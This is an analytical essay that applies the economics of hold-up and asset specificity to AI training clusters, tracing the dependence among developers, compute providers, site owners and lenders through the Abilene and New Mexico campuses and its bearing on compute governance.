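# Specialised AI training clusters and the hold-up problem: mutual dependence between developers and cloud providers, and its effect on compute governance

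## Hold-up, specific assets and the parties to a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, on one site or a few linked sites, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to train one model together. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often do not own the clusters they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent capacity from compute providers such as Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The compute provider often rents the land and building from another company, the site owner. A single site can cost tens of billions of dollars and is often built with one customer in mind.

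Hold-up occurs when one party to a contract would find it hard to leave, because it has sunk money it cannot recover or for some other reason, and the other party uses this to extract better terms after both have signed. A compute provider that has built for one developer might face a demand for lower rent, and a developer halfway through training a model might face a demand for higher rent. Economists call the relationship bilateral dependence when both sides would lose substantially by ending it.

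The hold-up problem also affects compute governance, which means overseeing or restricting AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. A government might, for example, require compute providers to report very large training runs or to cut off a customer that breaks a safety rule. Large sites suit such rules partly because they are easy to spot. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which follows construction through satellite images and permits, the cooling equipment of a big site is hard to hide, and 13 American data centres held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered to customers worldwide by late 2025. Rules must also be credible, which means that those they bind expect enforcement even when it would hurt the enforcer. A compute provider that depends on one customer for its income has a reason to be lenient with that customer.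 Dependence could also encourage compliance, since a developer that cannot quickly switch providers has more to fear from being cut off.

Economists developed the theory of hold-up about half a century ago by studying coal mines, car bodies and printing presses. Paul Joskow, whose study of coal contracts is among the theory's best-known tests, again put it at the centre of *Vertical Integration* (2025), a survey of when firms buy from suppliers and when they make things themselves. Little published work applies the theory directly to AI clusters, so most claims about dependence there are inferences from leases, prices and engineering.

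### How a choice of partners becomes dependence

The economist Oliver Hart gives a simple example of the hold-up problem in a UBS profile of his colleague Oliver Williamson. A coal mine is fixed in place. Before anyone builds a power plant beside it, the mine's owner can choose among many power companies, and they can choose among mines. Once a company has built there, it and the mine's owner have only each other to bargain with.

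Williamson named this the fundamental transformation. *Transaction cost economics* defines it as a change from competition among many bidders at the outset to a relation between a few parties during the contract and at each renewal. It happens only where the deal rests on significant investment in specific assets, meaning assets worth more in one trading relationship than in their next best use. Buying office paper requires no such investment, so the buyer can keep changing suppliers.

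OpenAI trains models in Abilene, Texas, on a campus that Oracle leases. By the commentator M.G. Siegler's account, Elon Musk's company xAI walked away from the site and Microsoft declined the lease before Oracle took it, so there were several possible tenants at the start. The size of the investment alone does not establish whether there would be several now that the buildings are up and the chips are installed.

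Sunk money would still be safe if the parties could write down what each must do in every possible event and a court could enforce it at once. Williamson thinks they cannot, because people mean to act rationally but have limited foresight, which leaves all complex contracts incomplete. A contract for a cluster might deal badly with a grid connection that comes a year late, a new chip that makes the installed ones unattractive, a change in export rules, or a network that runs slower than the developer expected but within the written specification. Hold-up is of little concern unless the assets are specific and the contract is incomplete. Michael Riordan (2007), in *Vertical Integration*, explains how the two conditions combine: specific assets lock the parties into the relationship, and gaps in the contract expose them to bargaining inside it.

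Even a clear and enforceable clause may not prevent hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, point out that a supplier can credibly threaten to break a contract illegally, because the customer suffers immediately while a court takes time to act.

Benjamin Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* argues that hold-up requires only an unforeseen change that the contract does not cover and too little reputation at stake to stop one side from exploiting it. Williamson defined opportunism as self-interest seeking "with guile", which Klein considers misleading because it suggests that hold-up requires bad faith. In Klein's standing example, General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body, the trouble came from a change in where General Motors wanted its plants. Klein's account is more useful for AI clusters, since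 it would include a compute provider that openly asks for a higher price because the contract does not cover some new requirement.

### The quasi-rent

The amount that one side can extract is called the quasi-rent, which is the value of an asset inside the relationship minus its value in the next best use. Klein and his two co-authors explain it with a printing press, and the same arithmetic applies to a cluster.

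A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and the printer's investment in it works out at another $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. Another publisher nearby would pay $3,500 at most. Once the press is in place, the original publisher can say that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The printer will probably accept, because nobody else will pay more. The sum at risk is therefore $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the printer could only move the press elsewhere, where it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs, and the sum at risk would rise to $3,000 a day.

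(The vocabulary varies. Klein and colleagues reserve "quasi-rent" for the $3,000 and call the $2,000 its appropriable part. Later writers such as Riordan simply compare the relationship with the alternatives, which gives $2,000 when the second publisher exists and $3,000 when it does not. The later usage is the one given above.)

The amount the publisher can extract does not depend on the $4,000 a day that the printer invested, and would be the same if the press had cost twice as much. Likewise, spending $40 billion on AI infrastructure does not by itself lock companies together, though people who write about the subject often infer that it does. If another customer would rent the $40 billion of chips tomorrow at the same price, the chips carry no quasi-rent. A cheap piece of equipment that only one customer can use may carry a large quasi-rent relative to its cost.

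The printer can also take advantage of the publisher. If the publisher has no other press available by tomorrow, the printer can claim breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500, and the publisher will struggle to disprove the claim. Klein and colleagues add that much of the damage comes from precautions. Publishers keep standby presses they would not otherwise want, and both sides invest less in equipment that would tie them to each other. A developer that spreads its work over several compute providers may be taking a similar precaution, although it may equally be short of chips.

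### Kinds of specificity

Assets become specific for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Williamson's list has four main entries:

- **Site specificity:** the asset depends on something beside it and costs too much to move, like a power plant at the mouth of a mine.
- **Physical asset specificity:** its design suits one partner, like the dies that stamp the panels of one car model.
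- **Human asset specificity:** people have learned skills that are worth most with one partner, like engineers who know the faults of one cluster.
- **Dedicated assets:** the equipment is ordinary, but the seller added it for one large buyer and would have too much of it if that buyer left.

Klein's version of the list also includes brand-name capital and temporal specificity, in which an asset's value depends on having it at the right moment. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, and they suggested that urgency explained the difference. A book publisher has time to use a press in another city. A developer racing its competitors to release a model seems closer to the newspaper publisher, so even a cluster with close substitutes elsewhere might give its owner leverage for a few months.

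### What looks like hold-up and is not

The owner of an expensive data centre can lose money without a hold-up. The most common worry in the financial press is about stranded assets, which can no longer earn what their owners expected. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) warns that AI data centres, with their specialised cooling, dense power supply and layouts made for AI chips, may end up stranded if demand for AI computing shrinks. Unlike a hold-up, which transfers money from one party to another, this kind of loss doesn't require opportunism. An owner would suffer it even if its customer had acted in good faith and then gone bankrupt, and no other party would gain what the owner lost.

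In practice, outsiders may find it hard to tell hold-up from real hardship. The publisher in the printing example says it is short of money, and a developer that asked for lower rent after a disappointing year would say the same, perhaps truthfully. An outsider would need to know whether the developer could pay the agreed rent, and whether it would still have asked for a reduction if the compute provider had another customer waiting.

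Market power that existed before the deal is distinct from hold-up. A chip maker with few rivals can charge a high price even to a buyer that has sunk nothing and could still drop the whole project. Klein and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an asset that its owner can transfer to another user at no cost, in a market that new competitors cannot enter. Such an asset earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent. AI chips before installation come fairly close to this case. If the seller would have asked the same price on the first day, the buyer's later dependence does not explain that price.

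Scarcity currently causes the most confusion. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management told investors that near-term capacity was effectively sold out, that prices for its newest chips were setting new highs, and that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years before. A developer renewing a contract in that market will pay more, but so will every new customer, and none of the increase need result from its being an existing customer. Scarcity still shifts the balance within existing relationships. When buyers are queuing, a compute provider can easily replace a developer that leaves, so the provider's quasi-rent shrinks, while the developer finds it harder to replace the provider. A glut would reverse both effects, so any judgement about who depends on whom applies only to a particular year.

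### Who puts money into a cluster, and for how long

Behind most rented clusters stands a chain of companies, each with its own exposure. Abilene shows nearly all of the links.

The chip maker, usually Nvidia, is probably the least exposed to any one site, since it can sell the same chips to another buyer until they ship. But it has invested in some of its customers, and Quinn Emanuel puts Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave at 7%.

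Lenders pay for much of the building. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common structure in which a separate company owns the data centre, borrows from private credit funds and other institutions, and repays them out of a long lease or a commitment to buy capacity. These lenders rely on the tenant at least as much as on the building. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that the tenant's creditworthiness and the guarantee behind the rent cap the debt's rating, however carefully the lease is drafted. According to Quinn Emanuel, construction loans usually last two to five years, after which the borrower must refinance. Some lenders take chips as security instead, as in a $7.5bn facility that CoreWeave announced in 2024, which was also secured on its customer contracts.

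At Abilene the site owner is a separate company of the kind BIS describes. Quinn Emanuel reports that the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank JPMorgan put about $13bn into it, including $10bn as debt. TechSpot gives a total of $15bn in debt and equity, which Blue Owl and the data-centre builder Crusoe raised for a campus of eight buildings and up to 1.2 gigawatts. Site owners invest in land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and they recover their money slowly.

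Oracle, the compute provider, leases the campus for 15 years, according to The Decoder. TechSpot reports that Oracle committed about $40bn to Nvidia chips for the campus. Oracle is a large, old company with other businesses, but specialised compute providers have less to fall back on. They also tend to be tenants. The newsletter measuredai, in *Neoclouds*, found that CoreWeave leased essentially all of its 49 data centres from others. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-centre lawyer at Haynes Boone, has compared such firms to the office-rental company WeWork, because they sign 15-year leases on buildings but shorter contracts with customers. In Williamson's terms, they return to small-numbers bargaining whenever a customer contract expires, while still owing years of rent.

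The developer, at the end of the chain, has usually bought neither chips nor buildings. Its main commitment is a promise to pay, and under a take-or-pay contract it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Increasingly, customers also pay in advance. CoreWeave took in $2.1bn of customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expected $9bn in prepayments, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Prepayment gives the compute provider some protection but exposes the developer to hold-up. The developer also sinks engineering work and time, which do not appear in leases and are harder to price.

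The split between chip and building costs matters because different companies own the two and they age at different speeds. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44bn, of which $30bn is computing hardware and $14bn everything else, or roughly two-thirds and one-third. The Abilene figures are similar, at $40bn for chips and $15bn for the site. The split is also similar for a newer, more expensive generation of equipment. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn of up to 3,557 racks per gigawatt at about $9.1m each, or $32bn of the $47bn. Other estimates put the building's share higher. The broker Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), assigned $3.4m per rack to computing hardware and $2.5m to physical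 infrastructure, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of capital cost. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable but rough working figure for the hardware's share.

The hardware wears out or becomes outdated much sooner than the building. In an undated model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI charges 24 cents a year for every dollar spent on servers and networking and 13 cents for every dollar spent on the building, rates that cover both repayment and the cost of capital. If two-thirds of the capital spending goes to hardware, these rates would make hardware about four-fifths of the yearly capital bill. The compute provider therefore has more money at stake than the site owner and less time to earn it back.

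### An illustrative case

In a hypothetical example, a compute provider rents a training cluster to a developer for $10bn a year, with four years left to run. The cluster is worth $14bn a year to the developer, so the developer is $4bn a year better off after paying the rent. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5bn a year to own and run, according to Epoch AI's model, so $10bn is a believable rent for a campus of roughly that size.

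Each side's quasi-rent is what it would lose if the deal ended, and calculating it takes two more numbers. The redeployment value, *r*, is what the provider could earn in a year from its next best customer, after refitting and vacancy. The exit cost, *e*, is what the developer would lose in a year by leaving, counting delay, a more expensive replacement and the work of moving. The quasi-rents are therefore 10 − *r* for the provider and *e* for the developer, not the $40bn of rent still to come or the developer's $4bn. The provider would accept any rent down to *r* rather than lose the developer, and the developer would pay up to 10 + *e* rather than leave, though never more than the $14bn that the cluster is worth to it. Hold-up can move the rent anywhere between those limits.

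Suppose another customer would take the cluster for $10bn a year and the developer could get an equal one elsewhere at the same price. Then *r* is 10, *e* is zero, and a $40bn contract leaves no room for hold-up. If the next best customer would pay only $6bn while the developer could still move freely, only the provider is dependent. The developer could push the rent down towards $6bn, and the provider would have nothing to threaten in return. The dependence becomes bilateral if moving would also cost the developer an extra $4bn a year. The rent could then settle anywhere from $6bn to $14bn, and each side could cost the other up to $4bn a year, or $16bn over the remaining term before discounting.

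The case is greatly simplified. It assumes that the developer stops paying when it leaves, which a take-or-pay contract would prevent, and that running costs are the same for every customer. It also spreads the losses evenly over four years, but most of the harm from an actual break would probably come in the first few months, when the developer has no cluster and the provider has no customer.

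## Site specificity and whether a campus is tied to one tenant

Site specificity, as Williamson defined it and Joskow used it in his coal studies, arises when a buyer and a seller place their assets side by side to save on transport and inventory, and the assets are then highly immobile. An AI campus cannot be moved, so its location is an obvious place to look for dependence, but immobility alone does not meet this definition.

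A power plant at the mouth of a coal mine fits the definition, since it needs no railway to bring its fuel and only a small stockpile. For a hold-up to be possible, though, the asset must also lack other users who would pay nearly as much. An office block in a city centre is just as immobile, but its owner doesn't depend on any particular tenant because others would rent the space.

Suppose, using invented figures, that power plants across the region pay $40 a tonne for delivered coal and that rail freight from the mine costs $15 a tonne. The mine could sell to a distant plant and keep $25, while the plant next door could buy from a distant mine for $40. The price between the neighbours can therefore settle anywhere from $25 to $40, and their two quasi-rents add up to the $15 of freight they save. Without a railway, the two could trade only with each other, and the range would be much wider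 even though both assets would be just as mobile as before.

Unlike the mine, a training cluster produces data, which travels over fibre at almost no cost, so its customer can be a thousand kilometres away. A campus does need to be near electricity and, for a single training run, near other chips. Site specificity is therefore more likely to tie a campus to its power supply than to its tenant.

### What can move and what another tenant would want

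The parts of a campus differ enough that each needs both tests: whether it can move, and whether another tenant would want it.

Land fails the first test. Its value to another tenant depends on what comes with it. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the tract at Abilene was mesquite scrub before its owners planned a cryptocurrency mine there, and that they changed the design after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. The land attracted both industries only because both wanted large amounts of power.

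The building cannot be moved, but several companies could use a large hall with power and cooling. How well the hall suits their machines is a separate matter of physical specificity.

The owner of a grid connection usually cannot move its capacity to another site. But the connection may be the part of a campus that another tenant would want most, since a new one of several hundred megawatts can take years to obtain. If one tenant leaves, the existing connection helps to attract the next, provided that the utility accepts the change.

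On-site gas turbines and fuel cells are built as separate units, so an owner could sell them to another site, though someone would have to pay to dismantle, transport and reinstall them. The gas pipeline would have to stay. How much a new tenant would want the plant depends on whether the site has another source of power. Abilene draws mainly on the regional grid, and Oracle has described the 350-megawatt gas plant there as a backup. In *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, the Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) explains that gas-fed generation would supply electricity to Oracle's planned campus in that state independently of the local grid, so any tenant there would need that plant or a replacement for it.

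A permit covers one place and often one design. When the New Mexico project replaced its planned gas turbines with fuel cells, it had to file new air permit applications, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. A new tenant that accepted the fuel cells could probably benefit from the finished permit, while one that wanted a different power plant might have to apply again.

Getting a permit mainly takes time, and delays become more expensive as construction advances. Based on Epoch AI's capital cost figures, each month that a finished one-gigawatt building waits for power costs roughly $150m. If the chips are already there, they add about four times that amount. Building quickly can therefore leave a company vulnerable to a late permit.

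Buried fibre stays in place, but almost any tenant can use it. The exception is a private route between two campuses, which is worth most to a company that uses both.

Nearly everything on a campus is hard to move, but most of it would be useful to another large AI company, so the assets are specific to the industry more than to one tenant. This protects the owner only while several companies are looking for large sites. In a slump, the alternative tenants would probably all stop looking at the same time.

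### Training across several sites

A campus might still suit one developer much better than others if a training run had to stay in one place. A developer that had filled half of a campus would then value the next plot more than any rival would. The site owner could ask that developer for a high price, but no other buyer would pay as much.

Training used to require all the chips to be at one site because they exchange data constantly. In each training step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. Frontier models are too large for one chip, so engineers also divide the model across chips. Chips that share a layer must swap intermediate results many times within each step, while groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model combine their results only once per step.

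Distance makes constant data exchange between sites impractical. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, so 10,000 exchanges in sequence would add 50 seconds to a training step. Combining results once per step adds only a few milliseconds of delay, but the volume of data is difficult to transfer.

If two sites trained a model with one trillion parameters together, each step would produce two terabytes of updates, or 16 terabits, at two bytes per parameter. The sites would need about 16 seconds to exchange these over a link of one terabit per second. If the calculations in each step took 20 seconds and could not overlap with the exchange, the chips would sit idle for 16 seconds out of every 36. A link ten times as fast would cut the idle time to about 7% of the total. Engineers can reduce the loss further by sending early results while the chips are still calculating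 later ones. One pair of modern fibres can carry more than ten terabits per second, so capacity is cheap compared with a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars, at least where a route already exists.

Companies have been splitting training runs across data centres for several years. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models this way in 2023, according to its technical report, and OpenAI used more than one data centre for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to link its new campus in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away, so that both could work on the same training run.

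Researchers have also found ways to send less data. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups merge their changes. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the largest model in those experiments had only 400 million parameters. Copies that train separately for longer can also drift apart, so a developer may need more computation to reach the same result. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread across sites. Much of the computing goes into producing attempts, and a distant site can do that with a recent copy of the model.

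A developer can therefore expand at a distance if it pays for the link and accepts some loss of efficiency. Like freight in the coal example, those costs cap what a neighbouring plot is worth. If splitting a run wasted 7% of a cluster that rented for $10bn a year, being next door would be worth up to $700m a year plus the cost of the link. A site owner could charge a substantial premium for that, but could not extract anything close to the whole rent.

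### The Abilene expansion

In September 2025 the companies behind Abilene announced a possible expansion of about 600 megawatts, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026). They dropped it six months later. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to long negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the expansion site from the builder, Crusoe, and Nvidia helped arrange the talks.

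Oracle objected to the coverage in a statement reproduced in Capacity's *Oracle denies it's abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026). Oracle said that two buildings were operating, the rest of the campus was on schedule, and it had finished leasing the further 4.5 gigawatts it had promised OpenAI. It did not say that the Abilene expansion itself would go ahead. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said that OpenAI had considered the expansion and chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. OpenAI had more than half a dozen American sites under development at the time.

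Microsoft took over the expansion site in Abilene after OpenAI and Oracle stopped expanding there. On 24 March, *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene* (Shih, 2026) cited reports that Microsoft would lease 700 megawatts. Three days later, Crusoe announced that it would build two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant for Microsoft, next to the eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI. The whole complex is planned to reach 2.1 gigawatts.

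Crusoe made its announcement only three weeks after the first reports of the withdrawal, and at least two large companies had shown interest. One was Microsoft, which by Siegler's account had earlier declined the lease that Oracle took. This is good evidence that the location had other potential users in early 2026.

Microsoft's deal is much weaker evidence about reletting a finished campus. The two buildings did not yet exist, so Microsoft could have them designed for its own purposes, and the project included a new power plant. A tenant taking over one of the original eight buildings would have to accept Oracle's layout and quickly find a use for the building. None of the eight has been relet, so the price a second tenant would pay is unknown. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI, the site's main user, which O'Brien puts at roughly 27%, although the two companies increasingly develop AI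 separately.

Nothing in the reporting suggests a hold-up. Oracle and OpenAI were still negotiating over the expansion, OpenAI had other sites, and Crusoe had other possible tenants. When all sides can walk away, a disagreement about financing is ordinary bargaining.

OpenAI's decision is some evidence of how much adjacency is worth. If OpenAI had needed all its chips on one campus, the plot should have been worth more to it than to Microsoft. Its willingness to build elsewhere fits the loosening of that requirement. This inference is uncertain, because OpenAI may have wanted the plot but been unable to agree on who would pay for it.

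### The force majeure notice in New Mexico

Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, has a committed tenant but no assured power supply. It covers about 1,400 acres near the Mexican border and would draw 2.45 gigawatts, and its backers value it at up to $165bn, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. A unit of Blue Owl, which also helped finance Abilene, is developing the site. Peck's *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (2026) reports that Oracle's promise to lease the site helped secure about $18bn in loans from some 20 banks in 2025.

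The fuel cells need an air permit and a gas pipeline, and both ran late. In March 2026 the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, approved a public hearing and delayed the permit decision by several months (Prokop 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). Construction continued anyway, and by July more than 2,000 people were working on the campus (Polk 2026, *ABC-7 Xtra Sunday*). Meanwhile Oracle, which called itself the project's "proud tenant", was urging the regulator to approve the fuel cells (Oracle 2026, *New Mexico Environment Department Letter*).

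The federal Bureau of Land Management authorised a right-of-way for the pipeline in May, but the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, twice refused to let the line cross state trust land. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) gives water use and emissions as her reasons. The pipeline company then moved the opening date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027.

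The state Supreme Court further delayed the project by pausing the permit proceedings. At the start of September, it refused a request to lift the pause from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, one of the companies behind the project (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*). On 17 September, it lifted the pause and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

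A week later, news came that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to Blue Owl's unit. A force majeure clause excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening date, and was not trying to leave. Oracle said the project was on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

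The lease is not public, but BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) carries a Reuters account of its terms from a person familiar with the matter. Oracle must secure the power and pay the cost of the debt, and it cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances. Blue Owl has about $3bn of equity in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development, which should rise to about 11% on completion. Oracle's force majeure notice prolongs the period of lower rent, so Blue Owl would start receiving the higher rent later, but for as many years as originally planned.

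On these terms Oracle has little power to hold up the site owner, because it has given up the equivalent of the publisher's threat to stop using the press in the printing example. If the higher yield applies to the same $3bn, the difference is about $60m a year, and a delay would postpone that money, not cancel it. Blue Owl has a fixed lease and no obvious way to demand more.

It is unclear whether the notice is valid, because Oracle accepted responsibility for the power and then cited power problems as beyond its control. These positions may be compatible, since a company can be responsible for obtaining a permit without controlling the officials who grant it. The coverage does not mention Oracle asking for lower rent or a shorter lease. Such a request would be better evidence of hold-up.

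Even so, Peck reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose, and that investors briefly demanded higher returns on notes for other data centres where Oracle would be the tenant. A site owner with only one tenant also has to worry about that tenant's troubles elsewhere.

Oracle stayed, so the campus never had to be relet. It would have been hard to relet at a good price, however many companies wanted capacity, because another tenant would have faced the same missing permit and pipeline. With power, the campus might have attracted several tenants. The redeployment value of an unfinished campus can therefore depend more on public officials than on the market for computing.

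New Mexico's authorities were not parties to the lease, but they had the strongest bargaining position of anyone involved. The pipeline was originally a $60m project (KANW, 2026), and the land commissioner could delay a campus worth perhaps a thousand times as much by refusing passage for part of the pipeline. The quasi-rent is most lopsided here because the commissioner's leverage came from the value of the campus the pipeline would serve.

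Oracle's alternatives limited that leverage. It was considering trucking in gas at about four times the pipeline price, as it had for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City, according to Nexithon Technologies. Trucks could temporarily replace the pipeline, but the fuel cells would still need the air permit.

The permit dispute did produce a concession. In mid-October the *Santa Fe New Mexican* published emails showing that independent modelling predicted more pollution than the project's developers had. Oracle then said it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30% (Heatmap News, *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case*, 2026). At first glance this looks like hold-up, because a company that had already invested heavily gave way to an authority that could delay it.

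But New Mexico might well have asked for the same cuts before construction began, because its officials objected to water use and pollution, which would have concerned them at any stage. The companies made delay more expensive for themselves by building before they had the permit, which gave them a stronger reason to compromise, whether or not officials meant to take advantage of that.

Bargaining with the state was also harder than bargaining with one landlord. The environment department decides on the air permit and the land commissioner on the crossing, while the state's Justice Department was opposing the federal environmental assessment of the pipeline. A concession to one would not bind the others. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that work on the power plant had not begun by 19 October. Searchlight New Mexico's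 *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reports that, at the end of the month, neither the environment department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision about the permit's tight timetable.

Investors can protect themselves from local delays most easily before they commit. Blue Owl, which had already backed Oracle's sites in Texas and New Mexico, stepped back from another in Saline Township, Michigan. *Oracle Faces Funding Setback as Blue Owl Backs Away* attributes this mainly to Oracle's debts and the proposed repayment terms, though Oracle disputed the account. A source close to Blue Owl also mentioned the risk that local politics would delay construction.

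## Physical asset specificity and whether the machines can serve another developer

Physical specificity would arise if a campus could attract many tenants but its machines suited only one of them. Coal-fired power plants are again a useful comparison. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) treated the match between a plant's boiler and its coal as one source of dependence between plants and mines. Engineers design a boiler for coal with a certain heat content, moisture, ash and sulphur. It can burn other coal, but less efficiently or only after expensive changes. A plant whose boiler suits one mine's coal therefore depends on that mine even if a railway could bring coal from a dozen others.

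Such a tie can loosen after the investment. When the United States tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in the 1990s, many plants began blending coals or switching to other types, so the original match mattered less.

AI chips are specialised for AI, but not necessarily for one customer. They are a poor choice for most ordinary computing, and an owner who could not rent them out for AI would lose nearly all of its investment. But if a rival developer would pay nearly the same rent, the current tenant gains little by threatening to leave. The tenant would have leverage only if the machines' design closely fitted its own methods.

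### Chips for everyone and chips from one cloud company

Nvidia and AMD sell the same chips to every customer that export rules allow. A developer that takes over a rival's Nvidia cluster gets chips it probably already uses elsewhere. Fewer developers have software that runs on AMD's chips, but the number is growing. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, Anthropic has agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's most powerful chips for data centres that the companies have yet to choose. They could not have agreed to this if the chips had to be matched to a particular building when ordered.

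Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium have a narrower market. Each company designed its chip for its own data centres and mostly rents it out through its own cloud service. If a developer leaves a Trainium cluster, Amazon can use the chips itself or offer them to other cloud customers. Trainium may still be the closest example in AI of physical asset specificity, because a design that follows one customer's needs will probably suit others a little less. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it was working with Amazon on future versions of the chip, and its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* called Amazon its primary training partner.

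Some TPUs now belong to neither Google nor a developer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36bn in which a separate company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in several states. If Anthropic stopped paying, the owner would have a very large stock of chips that few others could use immediately. The exceptions would be Google, which trains its own models on TPUs, and any developer that already had the software. Because there would be far fewer bidders than for Nvidia chips of the same value, the offers might be low, which would give Anthropic some leverage over the rent.

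### Racks, networks and cooling

Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in complete racks of 72, with the fast connections between the chips already in place. The racks are the same for every buyer, but the network that joins them varies from one cluster to another in how many switches it has, how much data can cross it at once, and which racks sit close together.

A new tenant can usually adapt to that network without touching the cables. Engineers divide a training job so that the most frequent exchanges stay inside a rack and the rarer ones cross between racks, and they can divide it differently to suit another layout. If the network were too slow for the new tenant's methods, the owner could replace the switches and cables with other standard ones. Suppose the network between racks makes up a tenth of the hardware cost, or $3bn of the $30bn that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt. Replacing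 all of it for a tenant with four years to run would add $750m a year, plus some weeks of lost rent. Even this extreme case would cost less than a tenth of a $10bn annual rent.

Liquid cooling ties the building to a type of machine more than to a tenant. The newest chips give off too much heat for fans, so pumps push coolant through metal plates on top of them and carry the heat to exchangers elsewhere in the building. A new tenant that keeps the chips can keep the cooling system too. The system needs refitting when the chips change, because the new ones may need different pipe connections, faster flow or cooler liquid. An older hall with only air cooling needs more work, including new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers.

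Electrical equipment raises the same difficulty. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes Nvidia's plan to feed racks with direct current at 800 volts from a converter beside each one. Present designs step grid power down in several stages to 415 volts and supply about 50 kilowatts to each rack. The new design could supply 500, so a hall with 100 megawatts for its chips would need 200 racks instead of 2,000. The owner would have to bring ten times as much power and cooling to each rack and would have floor space left over. This would be expensive, but it would cost the same whether the old tenant stayed and upgraded or a new one arrived, so neither tenant would gain leverage from it.

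A shared building design would make halls easier to relet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Sachin Katti of OpenAI has promised to develop a common design for AI data centres and publish it as an open standard. If other developers adopted it, a hall built for OpenAI would suit them too. OpenAI would lose some bargaining power over its providers, but they might charge it less because they would be taking less risk.

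### Moving the software

A finished model is mostly a very large set of numbers, which a developer can copy to any chip with enough memory. The code that trains or runs the model is harder to move.

Developers write much of their training software in general-purpose frameworks, and a program called a compiler translates it for the chip. The compiler rarely gets the best performance from the most demanding operations, so engineers write those by hand for one chip family. To move to another family, they must rewrite that code and divide the model among the chips again, because the number of chips with fast connections to each other differs between a TPU cluster and an Nvidia one. They must also check the results, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and a small error repeated through millions of steps can spoil a training run without causing an obvious failure.

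Anthropic has done this work for three chip families. It trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and says the mix lets it match each task to the best chip. Supporting all three is also an ongoing burden. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded answers partly to faults on its TPU servers, one of them in the compiler.

Little is public about how much it costs to port software to a different chip family. As an invented example, 200 engineers at $1m a year each would cost $100m over six months. If the port also left a $10bn-a-year cluster idle for two months, the wasted rent would be about $1.7bn. A developer can avoid most of that wasted rent by porting before it moves to the new cluster, and one that already uses several chip families has less to port.

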